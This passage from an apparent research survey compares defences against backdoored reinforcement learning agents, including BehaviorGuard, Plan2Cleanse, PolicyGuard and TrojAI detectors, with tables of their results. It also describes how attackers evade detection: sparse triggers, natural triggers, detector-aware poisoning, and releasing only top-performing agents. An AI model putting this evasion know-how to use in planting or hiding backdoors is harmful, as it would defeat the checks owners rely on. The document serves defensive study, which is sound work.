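According to Chen and colleagues, BIRD also needs clean data. *PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026) says that BIRD needs the agent's value network, which estimates future reward, and that SHINE needs a complete episode before it can identify the triggered steps.

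In *BehaviorGuard*, Yu and colleagues found that BIRD and SHINE were less effective when the attacker had kept the poisoned rewards within a limited range during training. In that setting, BIRD recovered 64% of the lost performance and SHINE recovered 72%. Across four Atari games, the full process took 1.3 hours with BIRD and 6.75 hours with SHINE.

Yu and colleagues found SHINE to be one of the strongest defences against ordinary attacks, but Chen and colleagues could not reproduce its published results on Atari, even with the official code and help from its first author.

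### BehaviorGuard: comparing actions with the agent's habits

BehaviorGuard ignores the observation and watches the probabilities that the agent assigns to its possible actions. From clean runs, the owner calculates the average probability μₖ of each action k and its standard deviation σₖ. At each later step, a program compares the current probability pₖ with these figures:

drift = ½ × the sum over all actions of ((pₖ − μₖ) / σₖ)²

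The program flags a step if its drift exceeds that of 95% of clean steps. By default, it intervenes only after five flagged steps in a row. If clean steps were independent, five false flags in a row would occur about three times in ten million. But successive steps in a game are similar, so the real rate will be higher.

Once it intervenes, the program replaces the agent's action half of the time. It uses the most common action at the same timestep in the clean runs, without checking the agent's current situation.

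| Task | No trigger | Trigger, no defence | Trigger, with BehaviorGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, score | 445 | 33 | 518 |
| Space Invaders, score | 722 | 114 | 783 |
| Seaquest, score | 1,663 | 141 | 1,656 |
| Pong, score | 16.9 | 2.1 | 18.2 |
| Two-player blocking game, wins | 48.7% | 18.3% | 47.8% |
| Two-player sumo, wins | 33.0% | 15.9% | 36.6% |
| Cooperative team (QMIX), wins | 99.1% | 21.9% | 96.9% |

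These are strong results, and the defence barely changed scores when no trigger was present. Calibration took only 19 minutes, and running 1,000 episodes took about 18% longer than without a defence. In Breakout, the defended agent did better under attack than it normally did without one. Yu and colleagues attribute such gains to "regularization effects" without explaining them further.

A fixed schedule of replacement actions can work only if episodes unfold in much the same way. In Randomized LavaWorld, where the lava moves each episode, the usual tenth move could lead into lava. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the defence may need recalibration when conditions change, for example when the agent meets new opponents.

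The drift formula could also have trouble with the lava cross. Suppose an agent always chooses its action with certainty, and in clean runs it moves forward 60% of the time and turns left or right 20% of the time each. An ordinary turn then has a drift of about 2.9 and a forward move about 0.6. The agent enters lava by moving forward, so the harmful step would have the lowest possible drift. A real agent is less certain, and its probabilities might reveal more, but a score that ignores the observation cannot distinguish a forward move onto the floor from one into lava.

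In competitive games, a clean agent's behaviour changes with its opponent's, so Yu and colleagues added a measure of how abruptly the pattern of drift changes. At a 1% false alarm rate, the combined detector caught 88% to 92% of attacks in three games, compared with 45% to 52% for the original measures alone.

### Plan2Cleanse: finding the trigger in advance

Plan2Cleanse, by Chen and colleagues, looks for triggers in a simulator before the agent is deployed, without needing the agent's weights. It treats the search as a planning problem and uses Monte Carlo tree search, which many game-playing programs use to choose moves. It tries a move for the opponent, simulates the agent's response and measures how much reward the agent loses. It then spends more time on moves similar to the most damaging ones so far, and extends them into longer sequences.

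The program stores the damaging moves it finds. During a real game, it checks whether the opponent's current move is close to one of them. If it is, the program simulates several possible actions for the agent over a short horizon and picks the one with the best expected result. Otherwise, the agent plays as usual.

To test the search, Chen and colleagues ran it many times from different random starting points, with up to 1,000 episodes per run. The table shows the share of runs that found at least one working trigger. In the mobile network tasks, the agents differed in how reliably the trigger set off their backdoors.

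| Task | Plan2Cleanse | PolicyCleanse | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race, four-legged robots | 94.6% | 59.5% | 58.6% |
| Race, two-legged robots | 99.7% | 60.9% | 3.0% |
| Mobile network, responsive backdoor | 93.6% | 94.9% | 1.3% |
| Mobile network, moderately responsive | 90.6% | 48.4% | 2.0% |
| Mobile network, rarely responsive | 73.5% | 12.1% | 1.5% |

The search found no triggers in clean agents, which matters because a search for damaging moves could find ordinary weaknesses instead. PolicyCleanse did no better than random moves in the four-legged race, which shows how much its performance depends on the task.

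Finding triggers didn't always lead to good play. In the two-legged race, the defence raised the agent's win rate under attack from 34.7% to 53.3%, above the clean agent's 47.0%. But in the four-legged race, the defended agent won only 31.3% of games, compared with 40.3% for the agent retrained by PolicyCleanse.

Corrections can take a lot of computation. Each one needs about 2,000 simulated steps in the robot races and 600 to 1,000 in Atari. In the mobile network, each needs only about 50 steps, which take 26 milliseconds on a desktop computer, fast enough for that application. The owner also needs a simulator while the agent is in use, although Chen and colleagues expect an approximate one to be good enough.

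For Atari, the program divides the screen into 49 squares, paints over one at a time and records which square changes the agent's action. If the same square stands out across many frames, the program treats it as a trigger. With the trigger present, the defence raised the Pong agent's average result from 0.03 to 0.95, where 1 means it always wins the point. This method suits a patch in a fixed place, so it would probably work less well on the lava cross, which has no fixed place in the agent's view.

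### PolicyGuard: measuring unfamiliar behaviour

PolicyGuard checks whether the agent's action fits the observation, based on what the agent did in clean runs. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. The uncertainty is low near the model's training examples and grows with distance from them.

Guo and Huang train the model on 20,000 clean episodes to predict an episode's final reward, but the detector uses only the prediction's uncertainty. The model expects complete episodes, so while the agent is still playing, the detector takes the episode up to the current step and attaches endings from recorded clean episodes. It calculates the uncertainty at the current step with each ending and averages the middle half of the results. If the average is high, it flags the step as suspicious.

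The table gives the average AUC for single steps. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. In a "trained" attack, one network learned both normal and harmful behaviour. In a "hard-coded" attack, a program switched to a separate harmful policy when the trigger appeared.

| Defence | Patch, trained | Opponent's moves, trained | Patch, hard-coded | Opponent's moves, hard-coded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
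| PolicyGuard | 0.856 | 0.859 | 0.868 | 0.878 |
| SHINE | 0.819 | 0.796 | 0.826 | 0.810 |
| STRIP | 0.900 | Not tested | 0.482 | Not tested |
| PolicyCleanse | Not tested | 0.718 | Not tested | 0.503 |

STRIP, a method from image classification, did better than PolicyGuard against trained patch backdoors, but it needs the agent's action probabilities, while PolicyGuard needs only the observations and chosen actions. PolicyGuard did better on hard-coded attacks, which matters mostly to owners who can use an agent but not inspect it, since anyone who could read the program might find the switch in the code.

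PolicyGuard raises an alarm but doesn't specify a response. Guo and Huang suggest that the owner could have the agent take a safe default action. Against Q-Incept, PolicyGuard caught 75% of triggered steps in Pong and 80% in Breakout, with false alarms on about 10% of clean steps. At that rate, false alarms would make the agent take the default action about 20 times in a clean episode of 200 steps. PolicyGuard took about 9% less time than SHINE to check for an attack.

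Guo and Huang also tested attackers who knew about the detector and tried to keep the planted behaviour close to normal. In two competitive games, these backdoors either failed to take hold, or they damaged the agent's ordinary performance and still raised the uncertainty.

Their proof that triggered steps have higher uncertainty is less reassuring because it assumes that the model's internal representation of a triggered step lies farther from the clean examples than that of an ordinary step. With a natural trigger, the observation alone may not be unusual, but its combination with the action could be, since a clean agent rarely walks forward with lava directly ahead. PolicyGuard might therefore catch the lava cross, but Guo and Huang did not test this.

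### Natural and sparse triggers in the run-time tests

None of the three 2026 defences faced a trigger like the lava cross or a sparse attack like BadRL.

| Defence | Triggers tested | When it can react |
|---|---|---|
| BehaviorGuard | Patches, textures, patches in a timed sequence, other agents' movements | After five flagged steps in a row, by default |
| Plan2Cleanse | Patches, opponents' movements, sequences of radio signals | As soon as the input matches a trigger it already knows |
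| PolicyGuard | Patches, opponents' movements | At the first triggered step, in principle |

The opponents' movements come closest to natural triggers because they are legal in the games, but Chen and colleagues built some of theirs from random actions or odd poses, such as bending one limb, and Guo and Huang drew theirs at random. An opponent trained to win might never move that way. These tests therefore show that the defences can handle legal triggers, but not necessarily ones that resemble normal play.

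Sparse attacks are a particular problem for BehaviorGuard. In Breakout, BadRL showed its trigger in only 0.47% of steps, at moments when the agent could lose a life through a single mistake. If the agent returned to normal after each trigger, it would never produce the five suspicious steps in a row that BehaviorGuard needs to intervene. Yu and colleagues found that a shorter window made BehaviorGuard intervene too early. They also found BehaviorGuard less reliable against TrojDRL's untargeted attack, and concluded that it works best when abnormal behaviour is sustained.

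PolicyGuard scores each step separately, so its design avoids this limitation. But in its tests, the trigger stayed on from the moment it activated the backdoor until the game ended. Guo and Huang evaluated the first four steps after activation because their agents usually needed at least seven harmful steps in a row to fail in Atari, and ten in the robot games. A well-timed attack may make an agent fail sooner.

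Plan2Cleanse can respond only to triggers it has found, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that its search may miss rare ones. Lost reward guides the search, so it works best when part of a trigger already reduces the agent's reward. The search has little to guide it if a trigger has no effect until the pattern is complete, as with an exact arrangement of wall colours.

### Checking agents before deployment

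An owner can also inspect an agent for poisoning without waiting for a trigger to appear. Such inspection was the main aim of TrojAI, a US research programme described in a final report by Reese and colleagues. In each round, the test team trained a set of clean and poisoned models. Competing teams submitted programs that estimated the probability that each model was poisoned, and the organisers ran these programs on models the teams had not seen.

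The final report analyses three reinforcement learning rounds, all with natural triggers. The team chose a recurrent network for Colorful Memory partly because it might make detection harder. The table covers only detectors that met a minimum standard. Lower cross-entropy is better. It penalises confident mistakes, and a program that always output "50%" would score 0.69.

| Round | Agents | Teams that met the standard | Detectors that met it | Mean AUC | Mean cross-entropy |
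|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized LavaWorld, August 2023 | 296 | 5 | 19 | 0.989 | 0.300 |
| Colorful Memory, September 2024 | 48 | 5 | 17 | 0.947 | 0.391 |
| Modified Safety Gymnasium, October 2024 | 80 | 4 | 8 | 0.950 | 0.294 |

These results are good evidence that a natural trigger doesn't hide a backdoor from someone who can examine the network. One team, Perspecta-PurdueRutgers, had an average AUC of at least 0.98 in all three rounds. But the averages leave out the detectors that failed, so they show what good detectors can do but are little help in judging a typical one.

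Some agents were much harder to classify than others. In Colorful Memory, the detectors were right 92% of the time when the trigger included a pattern at the far end of the corridor, and 77% of the time when it did not. Twelve of the 17 detectors misclassified one agent. In Modified Safety Gymnasium, accuracy varied from 82% to 95% depending on the position of one of the trigger's blocks. Agents with deep, narrow networks were also harder to classify.

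Detection also tended to be less accurate for better agents. In Modified Safety Gymnasium, accuracy was 84% for agents with a success rate of at least 98.5% in one of the two test environments, and 94% for the rest. Colorful Memory showed a similar pattern for agents that earned high rewards. An attacker might therefore make detection harder by releasing only the best-trained agents. The researchers could not reliably analyse this for Randomized LavaWorld.

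The programme published labelled examples of clean and poisoned agents from the same environments, which gave the teams an advantage most owners lack. Someone who downloads a single agent for a new task would first have to train such a collection, which Vyas and colleagues consider impractical for ordinary users.

Acharya and colleagues (2023), some of whom belonged to a TrojAI team, developed a method that relies on such a collection. Their *Universal Trojan Signatures in Reinforcement Learning* uses attribution, which measures how strongly each part of an input affects a network's output. As Vyas and colleagues describe it, the method makes small changes to the observation and calculates how much they alter the network's estimate of an action's advantage. A backdoored network may be unusually sensitive to the parts that make up the trigger, so a second program learns from labelled agents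 which patterns of sensitivity indicate a backdoor. The method worked in the programme's LavaWorld round, where the trigger was artificial, and in Randomized LavaWorld, where it was natural.

### Large models and the problem of removal

Detectors that work on small agents may not work on large ones. Reese and colleagues divide the programme's detectors into two main kinds, weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in a model's parameters without running it. It is fast and works best on small models when clean and poisoned examples are available, but on large models the traces of a backdoor become too small to stand out. Trigger inversion, which reconstructs the trigger, takes more computation but was arguably the most successful approach as models grew.

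Neither approach solved detection for the largest models. In a language model round held in the same month as Modified Safety Gymnasium, the detectors' AUC stayed below 0.6. Language models differ from game-playing agents in more than size, and Reese and colleagues found that methods often failed when moved from one kind of AI to another. Still, the low scores are a reason for caution about applying results from small grid worlds to much larger agents.

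Detectors can also find weaknesses that nobody planted, like the tennis ball that acted as a trigger for an unpoisoned image classifier. The programme found that models often develop such weaknesses. A positive result therefore doesn't prove that someone poisoned the model, though the owner may want to fix the weakness anyway.

Reese and colleagues describe completely removing a backdoor as an unsolved problem. Existing methods can weaken it, but the owner cannot be sure it is gone, and the repair may harm the model's normal performance. Yu and colleagues tested ordinary retraining and found both problems in Pong, where the agent's score under attack rose only from 2.1 to 3.0 and its score without the trigger fell from 16.9 to 7.1. In Space Invaders, retraining raised the agent's score under attack from 114 to 752, slightly above its normal 722.
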